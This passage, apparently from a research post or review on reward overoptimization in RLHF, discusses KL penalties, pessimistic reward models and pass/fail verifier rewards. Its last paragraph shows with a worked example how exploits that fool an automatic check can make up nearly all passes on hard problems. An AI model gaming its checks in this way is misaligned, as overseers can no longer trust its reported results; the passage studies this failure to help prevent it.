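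In that one experiment, they varied the penalty and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the base policy. The penalty acted much like stopping training early. At a given distance, it raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score, so practically all of the extra proxy reward was error. They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

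*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) tested dropping the KL penalty and correcting the reward model instead. With an ordinary proxy reward model, PPO without the penalty moved far from the base policy and performed badly, and adding the penalty helped a great deal. With a reward model trained to avoid overestimating unfamiliar responses, the penalty was unnecessary and even excluded some good policies far from the base policy. Distance itself was therefore not the problem. These results fit extremal Goodhart better than independent noise, which would be as common near the base policy as far from it.

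Much current training replaces the learned reward with an automatic check that an answer either passes or fails. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers rewards between 0 and 1, with pass/fail as a special case, and trains the policy to exceed a randomly chosen reward threshold. It weights each reward level by the inverse of how often the policy reaches it, so rare successes count more. Theorem 1 does not apply to these rewards, because their average cannot exceed 1.

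The check can still pass a response that it should have failed. Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the probability of every passing response by the same factor, so training doesn't change the share of passes that are exploits. Suppose the base policy solves a problem honestly once in 100 attempts and fools the check once in a million. Only about one pass in 10,000 is then an exploit. On a harder problem, which the base policy solves honestly once in 100 million attempts, the same exploit accounts for 99% of the passes, so a policy trained until it nearly always passes would be cheating on almost every attempt.
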